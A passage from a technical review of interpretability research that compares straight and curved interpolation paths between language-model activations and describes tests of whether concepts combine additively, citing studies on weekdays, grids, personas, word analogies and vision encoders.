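Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near some midpoints, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single answer.

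The table shows how well distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the curve of natural outputs. It also shows how far the outputs were from that output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance defined earlier.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight across | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
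|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straying figures are sums over the 50 points. For weekdays, the straight path averages 0.019 per point, which corresponds to an overlap of about 98% with the nearest natural output. Most outputs on these paths look natural, and the main fault is that the paths skip days. For ages, the average is 0.27, an overlap of about 76%, so the outputs on those paths seem unnatural.

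The correlations of 0.999 for distance along the curve are not very informative, because random points would also give high correlations. If we scattered 91 points at random in 64 dimensions, one for each age, and drew a curve through them in order of age, neighbouring points would all be about equally far apart. Distance along the curve would therefore still be nearly proportional to the difference in age. The low correlations for straight-line distances are more informative, because the two distances would agree if the ages lay along a line.

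### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the model produce each of 20 points along the curve of natural outputs. The search started from the straight path between the two averages and could change the activations only along the 32 main directions.

The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than the straight paths were. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variance of the resulting paths, compared with 42% for straight paths. The corresponding figures were 75% and 32% for months, 78% and 23% for letters, and 47% and 24% for ages.

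This is probably the better half of the evidence, because the search never used the activation curve, but the match for ages is loose. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to penalise activations whose length differed from the endpoints', to stop the search from taking a shortcut through unusually long activations, so searching for natural outputs is evidently not enough to find natural activations.

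### Three definitions of the shortest path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe straight paths, curved paths and the paths from the reverse search as shortest paths under different definitions of length. The length of a path π is

∫₀¹ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt,

where the matrix G, called the metric, sets the cost of a small step at each point and in each direction. They compare three metrics:

- The flat metric is G = I, the identity matrix. Every step costs its ordinary length, so the shortest path is straight.
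- The density metric is G = I/(α·p + β), where p is high where natural activations are common, and α and β are constants. Suppose α is 0.99, β is 0.01, and p is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere. A step off the circle then costs ten times as much as a step along it. From Monday to Thursday, the arc costs 2.7r, where r is the radius. The chord is only 1.95r long but costs 19.5r.
- The pulled-back metric is G = JᵀgJ + εI. This is the pullback metric from VAEs, except that J is now the Jacobian of the rest of the language model instead of a decoder's. The matrix g measures distances between outputs, and ε is small. For weekdays, at most seven of the 4,096 directions at any point affect the probabilities of the days, so the others cost almost nothing.

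They used the fitted curve as a proxy for the shortest path under the density metric, and the reverse search as a proxy for the shortest path under the pulled-back metric. They didn't compute either shortest path directly.

The pulled-back metric favours an ordered path only if the output metric g does. When two output distributions don't overlap, the shortest route between them through the space of all distributions is a direct fade from one to the other. Between Monday and Thursday, the route through Tuesday and Wednesday is about three times as long as the direct fade. Michelis and Becker found the same with a digit classifier. Wurgaft and colleagues get the ordered path only because they measure output distances along the fitted curve.

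They saw this difference in a small network trained to predict the next frame of a game in which a car has to get out of a valley. When they asked for a direct fade between two car positions, the activations they found left the curve. When they asked for natural outputs in between, the activations came back to it, with an average distance of 0.29 against 2.22 for the straight path. On an example straight path, the decoded frames also showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its final position. (The researchers calculated this network's output probabilities from distances to average activations, so some of the agreement between activations and outputs is built in. The decoded frames don't have this problem.)

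### Rows and columns on a curved surface

The most important experiment for the question of composition uses a 5 × 5 grid. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned a noun, such as "film" or "rain", to each position and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. Earlier work had shown that models given such walks learn which words are neighbours and rearrange their activations to match the grid. That arrangement of activations can't come from the words' ordinary meanings, because the nouns were assigned arbitrarily.

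The average activations for the 25 positions lie on a surface shaped roughly like half a sphere. The researchers fitted a smooth surface through them, with row and column as its coordinates. Moving along the row coordinate changed the row in the model's output and barely changed the column, and moving along the column coordinate did the reverse. The output jumped along straight paths between the same positions. The results were similar on a 9 × 9 grid with one pair of opposite edges joined to make a cylinder.

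So a model can have separately controllable parts even though straight paths between its states fail. As shown earlier, this can happen even when the parts combine by exact addition. On a curved grid, the failure can be particularly misleading. Number the rows and columns from −2 to 2, and give row r and column c the state

(r, c, −(r² + c²)/2) = (r, 0, −r²/2) + (0, c, −c²/2).

This is a dome and also the sum of one vector for the row and one for the column. A straight path from (r, c) = (−2, 0) to (2, 0) should change only the row. Its midpoint is (0, 0, −2), which is a distance of 2 from the correct state, (0, 0, 0), at the centre of the grid. All eight positions around the centre are closer to the midpoint, at 1.7 to 1.8, and six of them are in the wrong column. A researcher who tested this model with straight paths could easily conclude, wrongly, that it mixes up rows and columns.

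However, the success of the curved paths doesn't show that the real states are additive. If we replace the height of the dome with r·c, we get a saddle. We could steer rows and columns separately along the saddle too, but changing the row would move the state in a different direction in each column, so no sum of part vectors fits. The fitted surface also passes exactly through all 25 averages, each labeled with its correct row and column, so even 25 unrelated states would give separate control at those points. The fit doesn't guarantee anything about the points between them, so the smooth transitions there are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues illustrate the separate control with plots but don't score it.

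Weekdays can also form a surface. The researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B questions that add as many as 20 days to a weekday. The model becomes less certain of the answer as the number of days grows. When the researchers averaged the activations separately for small and large numbers, the averages formed a series of circles that together made a curved cylinder. Moving around any one of the first three circles still produced the days in order, with more uncertainty on each successive circle.

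In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B random walks on a 6 × 6 grid. As the walks got longer, the model's activations for successive words turned less sharply from one step to the next. Hosseini and colleagues measured the route that activations take as the model reads a walk, but didn't patch in any states between those activations, so their result doesn't show whether straight paths across the grid work.

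### Separate control without addition

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which two parts, the mean and spread of a distribution, seem to be separately controllable but not additive. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. The average activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay on a curve. Moving activations along the curve changed the mean of the prediction and kept its spread close to 100. Moving them in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the prediction much wider by the time its mean reached 500.

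The researchers then tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. They started from the activations for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then added one displacement for the change in mean and another for the change in standard deviation. The predicted activations didn't match the real ones.

The wide predictions on the straight path are surprising for a mathematical reason. Sarfati and colleagues changed the activation after the last layer, where only a rescaling and a matrix multiplication remain, so the midpoint of a straight path gets the average of the endpoints' token scores, apart from the rescaling. For exact normal distributions with standard deviation σ, that average is

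½[−(x − 300)²/2σ² − (x − 700)²/2σ²] = −(x − 500)²/2σ² − 200²/2σ².

The last term doesn't depend on x, so this is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread, and the straight path would have been ideal. Rescaling a short midpoint to the usual length would multiply the scores and make the distribution narrower, so the midpoint's shortness can't explain the extra width. Presumably the model's scores differ from the formula far from the mean.

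The model also makes wide predictions when the numbers in its list change abruptly. When their mean switched from 300 to 700, the mean of the prediction adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 numbers to recover. An output that looks unnatural compared with predictions for steady lists can therefore still resemble what the model produces when its evidence has just changed.

### What the fitted curve guarantees

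The curves for weekdays and ages raise the same concern as the grid surface. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and patching in Tuesday's average should produce "Tuesday" whatever the curve looks like elsewhere. A curve drawn through the days in a scrambled order would presumably have produced outputs in that order.

For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order themselves. For weekdays and months, they used the labels only to compute the averages and inferred the order from the averages' positions along the two main directions, so the circular order is a finding about the model.

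A useful baseline would be a path made of straight segments from each day to the next. With seven days evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, each segment's midpoint is 0.90r from the centre, so this path would probably give outputs similar to those of the curve. If it did, most of the curve's benefit would come from passing through Tuesday and Wednesday, and the exact shape of the path between days would matter little.

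The curved and straight paths also differ in more than shape. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 main components of each prompt's activation on curved paths, leaving the rest alone, but replaced all 4,096 numbers on straight paths. The two kinds of path also have slightly different endpoints.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues reran the four tasks and replaced the same 64 components for both kinds of path. They also tested a learned path, which they found by training a small network to match distances between outputs. It replaces the whole activation and doesn't need labelled averages for its fit. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from natural ones. (The scale differs from that of the earlier table.)

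| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Fitted curve, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned path, whole activation | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The fitted curve no longer has a large advantage. For weekdays this is hard to interpret, because neither the straight path nor the curve changed the model's output much, and the target day had a probability of only 5% at the end of either path. It isn't clear why the curve worked so much better in the original study. The two studies used different sets of prompts, and Oozeer and colleagues name the instruction-tuned version of Llama in one place and the ordinary version in another.

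For months and ages, both paths did reach the target answer, and the straight path scored slightly better. Yet the curve still passed through 82% of the months and 95% of the ages that lay between its endpoints. So the ordered passage survives the fairer comparison for these concepts, while the difference in naturalness does not. (As noted earlier, the score doesn't penalise a path for skipping values.)

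The learned path did well on weekdays and months but badly on ages, where it visited only 14% of the ages in between. This is expected from a metric that favours direct fades between outputs. Oozeer and colleagues also computed the pulled-back metric exactly for weekdays, and the resulting path differed from the learned one by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. However, both searches started from the straight path. The study also has no straight-path baseline that replaces the whole activation, so we can't tell how much of the low score for weekdays comes from the shape of the path.

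### Shrinkage towards the centre

A straight path across a circle goes inwards and then outwards again, which resembles the problem of short midpoints in GANs. Keeping the activation's length constant may not solve this. The questions about weekdays all have the same wording, so their activations probably share a large common part. Suppose this part is perpendicular to the circle and three times as long as the circle's radius, r. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is then only 5% shorter than the endpoints, and restoring its length increases its distance from the circle's centre only from 0.22r to 0.23r.

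Keeping the path at a constant distance from the circle's centre would help a great deal, because it would move the midpoint out to the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday. On a perfect circle, the corrected path follows the feature manifold exactly, so shrinking towards the centre and leaving the curve are the same failure. The correction needs only the endpoints and the centre, so comparing it with a fitted curve would be a good test of whether fitting adds anything. It can't work for January and July if they are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is the centre. None of these studies reports trying it.

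Of these studies, only *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) compares its curved paths with a length-preserving path between activations. Xu, Xu and Wu studied about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", in three language models. They represented each persona by its average activation minus the activation without a persona. To go from one persona to another, they linked neighbouring personas in a network, found the shortest route through it and smoothed that route. They then added the resulting vectors to the model's activations during conversations.

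The table covers 50 pairs, taken from the quarter of pairs for which this route departs most from a straight line. Consistency is how similar the model's replies at each point are to each other. Steady change is the share of steps on which a personality score moved towards its final value, so random movement would give about 0.5.

| Path | Consistency: Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Steady change: Llama, Qwen, Mistral |
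|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.58, 0.55, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.47 |
| Spherical | 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 |
| Chain of neighbouring personas | 0.67, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.53 |
| Smoothed chain | 0.72, 0.69, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.65, 0.63 |

Spherical interpolation achieves between a seventh and a quarter of the smoothed chain's improvement over the straight path, so shrinkage seems to explain some of the straight path's failure, but not most of it. The unsmoothed chain achieves about two thirds or more of the smoothed chain's improvement in consistency and about a third of its improvement in steady change. Visiting real personas along the way therefore accounts for much of the benefit, which may also be true for weekdays.

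These results may not carry over to patched activations. Xu and colleagues added a vector to each activation, so spherical interpolation preserved the length of the added vector but not the length of the activation.

### Where straight paths do as well

Xu and colleagues found that all the methods performed about equally for pairs of personas whose route through the network was nearly straight. On Mistral, spherical interpolation did slightly better than the smoothed chain on steady change (0.64 against 0.63).

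Results for broader behaviours are also mixed. Raval, Song and colleagues (*Curveball Steering*, 2026) mapped activations into a space that includes products of their components, moved them in a straight line there, and mapped them back, which gives a curved path in the original space. They compared this with ordinary straight-line steering on eight behaviours and traits in two small models. The first four rows below give the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a trait score out of 100, assigned by another language model.

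| Behaviour or trait | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Llama 3.2 1B: curved | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
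| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, straight steering in 5, and they tied in one. For rudeness and for accepting correction, the method with the larger effect differed between models, so the advantage doesn't seem to be a fixed property of either concept. These figures measure how strongly steering changes behaviour, so a path could score well even if its in-between outputs were poor.

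Raval and colleagues attribute the advantage of curved steering to the shape of activation space. As evidence, they trained VAEs on activations and divided the shortest distance between two latents, measured through the decoder, by the ordinary distance between them. Many of the ratios were well above 1. But a high ratio is evidence of curvature only if the two distances are on a common scale, since a decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space. Their method also adjusts the size of each step to the activation's position, which straight steering with a fixed strength can't do, so part of its advantage may come from better step sizes.

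## Testing combinations of concepts directly

A straight path from a red square to a blue circle leaves out the red circle and the blue square, so testing how a network combines colour with shape requires recording its state for all four. This takes little more work than an interpolation test, and most of the analysis doesn't involve interpolated states.

### The grid procedure

For two attributes, such as colour and shape, the test goes like this:

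1. Choose a layer and position, and record the activations for every combination of values. Use several inputs per combination, vary whatever shouldn't matter, and average. This gives a grid of states z(a, b).
2. Fit a constant and one vector per part by averaging, as described earlier.
3. Subtract the fitted sum from each state to get the interaction term, and calculate its share of the grid's variance.
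4. Shuffle the states among the cells, fit again, and repeat many times. If the parts add up, the real interaction term should be much smaller than the shuffled ones.
5. Predict the state for (a′, b′) from the other three corners, as z(a, b′) + z(a′, b) − z(a, b). Patch in the prediction, then the real state, and compare the outputs.
6. Patch the midpoints of the two diagonals into the same run and compare their outputs. (With additive states the midpoints coincide, as shown earlier.)

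The shuffled baseline is necessary because sums of part vectors explain some of the variance in any set of states. Even if the states in an n × n grid are unrelated, the sums explain about 2/(n + 1) of the variance, which is 18% for a 10 × 10 grid and 67% for a 2 × 2 grid.

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) leaves out one item, fits attribute vectors to the rest, and compares the omitted item's predicted embedding with its real one. It then repeats the test after shuffling which attributes belong to which item.

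Sampling noise also makes the prediction in step 5 differ from the real state, even if the parts add up exactly. The prediction and the real state together contain the errors of four averages, so in that case they should differ by about 1.4 times the distance between two averages of the same combination taken from different inputs.

In a 2 × 2 grid, steps 5 and 6 both measure the interaction term. The predicted corner is off by four times that term, and the two midpoints differ by twice that term. But the later layers receive very different states in the two steps. If the concepts' contributions add, the predicted corner is a state that the network normally produces, whereas both midpoints may lie in a region that the later layers handle badly. The midpoints could produce the same meaningless output for that reason alone, so the predicted corner is usually the better test.

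Another test is whether the features' effects on the output add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) keeps different subsets of an activation's sparse-autoencoder features and records the model's response to each subset. It then calculates how much of the variation in those responses is not explained by the sum of the features' individual effects. The unexplained variation must be zero if the later layers are linear (apart from a constant) over the tested states. A large amount may therefore come from the later layers rather than from how the network builds its states.

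### Four words

The best-known prediction of a fourth corner is "king − man + woman", which should give "queen" in a space of word vectors. Suppose the vectors have two numbers (these are invented):

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Commoner | man (6, 1) | woman (6, 2) |
| Royal | king (1, 6) | queen (2, 6) |

Calculating "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (1, 6) − (6, 1) + (6, 2) = (1, 7). The nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, followed by "queen", at 1.41. The usual test excludes the three input words, so the answer is "queen", which counts as a success. But the displacement from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1), and the displacement from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0). These are perpendicular, so the words have no common direction for gender.

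This is also hard to see from the overall fit of the grid. The interaction term is (0.25, −0.25) for "queen" and "man" and (−0.25, 0.25) for the other two words. Sums of part vectors explain 98.8% of the variance, well above the 67% expected for unrelated states, but royalty alone accounts for 97.6%. Gender and the interaction term account for 1.2% each, so the gender vector describes only half of what changes between the male and female words.

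A test should therefore compare the interaction term with the separate effect of each part. It should also compare the prediction with a simple baseline, such as reusing one of the three known states. In this example, the state for "king" is closer to the state for "queen" than the prediction is.

### What the analogy test measures

These problems also occur with real word vectors. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested vectors from word2vec, a widely used method, on a standard set of analogies in 14 categories. When input words were allowed as answers, the nearest word was the input in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the input in the position of "woman" in another 5%.

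The rule was 60% accurate in one of the spaces. Choosing the nearest neighbour of the word in the position of "king", and ignoring the other two words, was 24% accurate. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour was 70% accurate, and even moving in the opposite direction to the rule was 45% accurate. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbour, so the test can succeed without any consistent displacement from singular to plural.

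When Linzen reversed analogy questions about American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%, even though reversing an analogy changes only the sign of the displacement. Part of the reason is probably that many cities share a state, so a single displacement can't lead from every city to its state and back.

The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the method gets worse as the related words become less similar. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that displacements for the same relation usually aren't similar enough for the arithmetic to work. It also argues that word vectors may still contain regularities that the analogy test measures badly.

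Patching the predicted state into a network avoids the search for a nearest word, but an inaccurate prediction may still produce the expected output if the later layers give the same output throughout a large region. A researcher should therefore also patch in the three known corners to check that they don't produce the expected output too.

### Additive parts in vision models

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh's theorem, mentioned earlier, derives additive states from what a model can do with new combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements for linear classifiers that read concepts from an embedding:

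- **Divisibility.** For every combination of concepts, some region of the embedding space makes the classifiers output that combination.
- **Transferability.** Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all of them.
- **Stability.** The classifiers give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from.

One kind of permitted set contains a starting combination, such as a red square, and one combination for each concept that differs from the starting one only in that concept. Standard training moves a linear classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Stability requires this boundary to be the same for every permitted set. Every state must then lie exactly on the margin, so changing the shape can't change the score for colour.

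The colour classifier's weights then point along the difference between the states for a red input and a blue input that are otherwise the same. Because the weights and the margin are the same everywhere, this difference must be too, which makes the states additive. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so shape displacements must be perpendicular to colour displacements. Conversely, in this setting, any additive states with perpendicular parts meet the requirements.

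This proof depends heavily on stability. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings in which linear classifiers identify every concept perfectly, even though sums of part vectors explain as little as 32% of the variance. High accuracy on individual concepts is therefore weak evidence that states are additive.

They then measured how closely the theory fit three kinds of trained models: CLIP, its relative SigLIP, and DINO, a family of image encoders that learn without captions. They used three image collections with known concepts, such as shape, size and position. They rescaled the embeddings to vary equally in every direction so that one strong concept would not dominate, as royalty does among the four words. In an invented example where the embeddings contained no information about one of the two concepts, rescaling lowered the explained variance from 99% to 56%.

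Sums of part vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variance, but a random baseline explained 12% to 42%. The directions for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. So these models are partly additive, but some of the explained variance doesn't depend on what they learned.

As the theory predicts, models with more additive embeddings were also more accurate on new combinations, with classifiers trained on 10% of all combinations. But this is only a correlation across models, and better-trained models might do well on both measures for other reasons.

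The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns linear classifiers. If nonlinear layers come before the classifier, Uselis and colleagues count them as part of the encoder, so the result applies to the states after those layers and not to a middle layer where one might patch.
- It assumes that an input's embedding doesn't depend on any context. A language model's activation for "red" depends on the words before it, so the result doesn't carry over directly.
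- The main proposition covers concepts with two values. Some of the measured concepts have more than 60, so for them the additive form is a natural extension and not something the proposition proves.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh applied a similar test to scenes with two objects. They subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added the vector for an object that differed in one attribute. On computer-rendered scenes, classifiers identified the intended scene from the edited CLIP embeddings with 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 86% when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects. Whole objects therefore behave much like additive parts of a scene in CLIP, though an object's vector depends somewhat on whether the object appears alone.

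### Models that compose without interpolating

Liang and colleagues distinguished composition from interpolation in experiments with diffusion models that draw a horizontal and a vertical stripe. A model composes if it can produce the position pairs (a, d) and (c, b) after training on (a, b) and (c, d). It interpolates if, for example, it can produce a stripe at position 16 after training on positions 15 and 17.

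The model described earlier usually misplaced a stripe whose position was missing from its training images. Liang and colleagues then trained another model on the same images plus pictures of single stripes at every position. This model performed well on both stripes throughout the missing range, even where neither position had appeared in a picture of two stripes. So the original model failed because individual positions were unfamiliar, not because the combinations were.

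A model trained only on images of single stripes tended to draw just one of the two stripes, so it had learned each part but not how to combine them. When the training set also included combined images, relatively few of them were enough for the model to learn this. In a related test with blobs, using only 20% of the combined images made little difference.

These models could compose concepts but had trouble interpolating, and the trouble grew gradually as the missing range got wider. The experiment could not have detected the reverse, a model that interpolates but can't compose. As Liang and colleagues point out, a model that could interpolate would fill in the missing range whether or not it could compose.

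This may be because the model represented positions more like separate categories than like points along a line. In a model trained on blobs, different horizontal positions had nearly perpendicular directions, with some overlap between neighbours, and so did different vertical positions. Adding these directions can combine any known horizontal position with any known vertical one, but the model has no existing state for a position missing from training. Moving in a straight line between the states for two distant positions would presumably fade one position out while fading the other in.

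Even if a network represents concepts separately, its later layers may not use them separately. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) trained networks on inputs that already encoded a blob's two coordinates separately, leaving out images with the blob in a central region. Ordinary feedforward networks could still fail to draw blobs there, although each coordinate had appeared in other combinations. A network's states may therefore form a perfect grid even when it performs poorly on new combinations.

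### When the interaction term holds the answer

For some tasks, a compositional computation has to produce an interaction term. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts in which a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and an interval of the same length runs from May 13 to a missing date. The model has to find the interval between the first two months and add it to the third, which gives July.

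They varied the three months independently and split the activation at the last token into a constant, one vector for each month, a term for each pair of months, and a term for all three. This is the grid fit with one more attribute. Because the months repeat in a cycle, information about the interval can't appear in the vectors for single months, so it has to be in the interaction term for the first two months. The answer has to be in the term for all three.

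In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct month was among the top three predictions 85% of the time. Around layers 15 to 17, removing the term for the first two months greatly reduced this accuracy. From about layer 18, removing the three-way term had this effect instead. When Arora and colleagues kept only the constant and the three-way term in these later layers, the model performed better than it did without intervention.

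This model combines months by a simple rule, subtraction followed by addition. The interaction terms contain the results, so a researcher who looked only at the additive share might conclude that the model fails to compose months. The pattern appeared across several model families and also for weekdays, hours and musical notes.

The other two pair terms also had a regular structure, but removing them hardly affected accuracy. Control experiments suggest that this structure can arise just because the months occur together in text. Regular structure in an interaction term therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the term, and testing whether it does requires removing or replacing the term.

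### Adding a persona to a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the effects of a persona and a task add together in prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". For each persona and task, Xu recorded activations for four prompts: a neutral persona with a neutral task, the persona alone, the task alone, and both together. To predict the activations for both together, Xu took the changes from the neutral activations produced by the persona alone and the task alone, and added both to the neutral activations. Xu then patched the prediction into the full prompt at its last token and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the next ten tokens' probabilities changed.

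In Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence rose with the depth of the layer Xu patched, from 0.0004 for layer 6 to 0.03 for layer 10, 0.37 for layer 14 and 1.37 for layer 18. Two small Qwen models also showed little change in the early and middle layers. Xu concludes that persona and task combine almost additively in those layers.

The very low values at early layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the persona text remains in the prompt and later layers can still attend to it. In a control at layer 14, Xu removed the persona's displacement instead of patching in the sum, then checked longer outputs for words typical of the persona. At least one such word appeared in 15 of 24 outputs, compared with 14 for the additive prediction and 16 for the unpatched model. Without the persona text, only 1 of 24 outputs contained any. The patched state evidently contributes little to these words,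 so the additive prediction could pass this test even if it were inaccurate.

Another experiment removed the persona text from the prompt, so that only the patched state could supply the persona. The median divergence from the intended output was 3.05 with no patch, 2.84 with the additive prediction and 2.64 with the real state for the combination. The real state reduced the divergence by only 13%, which fits Xu's conclusion that a persona's influence is spread over many positions. The additive prediction reduced it by about half as much, which suggests that the prediction misses a good part of what the real state provides.

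The cosines need a baseline too. For longer personas, the cosine between the predicted and real displacements at layer 14 was 0.82. The persona and task displacements had a cosine of only 0.17 with each other. But if they were equally long and the combined state ignored the task completely, the cosine between the predicted and real displacements would still be 0.77.

### Predicting errors from angles

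*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that concepts with similar directions interfere with each other when both are active, so a model should make more mistakes when combining them. Its measure uses only the representations of the individual concepts, not the representation of their combination.

To predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer a two-part question correctly, researchers measured interference using the angle between the activations for the two parts. For the question of when the author of *1984* was born, the parts were "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell". They included only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly when asked separately. After they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Grouping removes much of the variation between individual questions,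 so the measure is probably less reliable for any single question.

The same measure predicted errors when the model had to recall a fact in another language, and it did better than a simple baseline in every language tested. It also worked in small transformers that Lu and colleagues trained on SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice". Training these models on a wider range of commands made the concept directions closer to perpendicular.

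These results fit the theorem about vision models, which also requires perpendicular parts. But Lu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the angles inside a trained model causes errors, so a common cause, such as how often the concepts appeared in training, could explain both the angles and the errors. The angles also don't show whether the state for a combination is the sum of its parts.

### Adjectives and nouns

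Adjectives are a useful test because they don't all combine with nouns in the same way. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared models' answers to questions about such inferences with what simple classifiers could extract from the models' activations.

The classifiers did better than chance across models and layers, and usually did best in the middle layers. The models' own answers varied much more. On one task, the base version of Llama 2 7B had a weighted F1 score of 78 out of 100, while the instruction-tuned version scored 18. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models form compositional representations but don't consistently use them.

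Both halves of this conclusion are open to question. A classifier might predict the correct inference from the adjective alone, since "alleged" usually blocks an inference that "red" allows. Ruling this out would require a grid in which the same adjectives lead to different answers with different nouns. The models' failures may also come from how they respond to the prompt rather than how they combine words. Five of the twelve scores on the task with elephants and vehicles are exactly 33.33, which is what a model that always gives the same answer would score if the two answers were equally common. Dhar and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the information the classifiers found.

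### Two routes to the same answer

Even a successful test of states doesn't reveal how the model computes its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 (3B) sometimes shows an intermediate answer in its activations and sometimes goes directly to the final one. They also found a geometric property that helps predict which happens.

For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a single displacement, of the kind used in word analogies, from the embedding of the input to the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the final answer. The better this simple geometry fitted a task, the less the intermediate answer tended to appear (r² = 0.65 across tasks), so there was less evidence of step-by-step computation.

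Part of this relationship may have a simpler explanation. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so adding the same displacement to every film's vector could give a result near those of birth years in general, without identifying the year the director was born. Shuffling the answers within each task would show how much of the fit depends on pairing each input with its correct answer.

On four of the tasks, Llama 3 models failed many combined questions even when they could answer each step separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Models that write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18% of these questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

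A fourth-corner test on a two-step task could succeed whichever route the model takes, because it compares only states and outputs, not the steps between them. To find the route, one would have to change the intermediate answer, for example by replacing the network's representation of one director with that of another and checking whether the predicted birth year changes to the new director's.

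## Judging interpretability claims that rest on interpolation

Researchers often use interpolation to draw conclusions that go beyond whether a path is smooth or breaks down. They may conclude that a model understands its data rather than memorizing it, that a state between two inputs is one of the model's own concepts, or that the model does or doesn't represent features as directions. A path between two activations provides only part of the evidence for any of these conclusions.

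### Understanding or memory

A smooth path counts against memorisation only if the model couldn't have stored the outputs along it. With an image model, one can leave a range of values out of training, as Liang and colleagues did with stripe positions, and check whether a path between the states on either side of the gap produces the missing values in order. Searching the training set for the closest match to each output also helps.

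This is harder with a language model, because we can rarely be sure that anything about apples or weekdays is new to it. An invented arrangement avoids the problem, such as the grid of arbitrary nouns described earlier, which Llama had to learn from its prompt. Straight paths across that grid still jumped, so a model can learn something new and fail a test of smoothness.

### Mixing apples and bananas

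In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) claim that models give meaning to states between words. They interpolated linearly between the input embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" (the vectors a model looks up before its first layer) and put each mixture in place of the fruit word in several prompts. They tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

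When they asked Llama 3 8B whether the mixture was red, the answer moved smoothly from yes to no. When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was yes along the whole path. When they asked for its most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 answered "green" partway along the path. To check that the mixture wasn't simply the embedding of another word, they asked the models to repeat it, and only words related to apples and bananas came up.

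Marro and colleagues infer that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. More generally, they write that language models "assign a semantic meaning to their embedding space", though one that doesn't match human intuition.

The "fruit" answer is easy to explain because, as shown earlier, a linear classifier that gives both endpoints the same label also gives that label to every point between them. "Green" is more interesting because it is not the top answer at either endpoint.

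### How averaging can produce green

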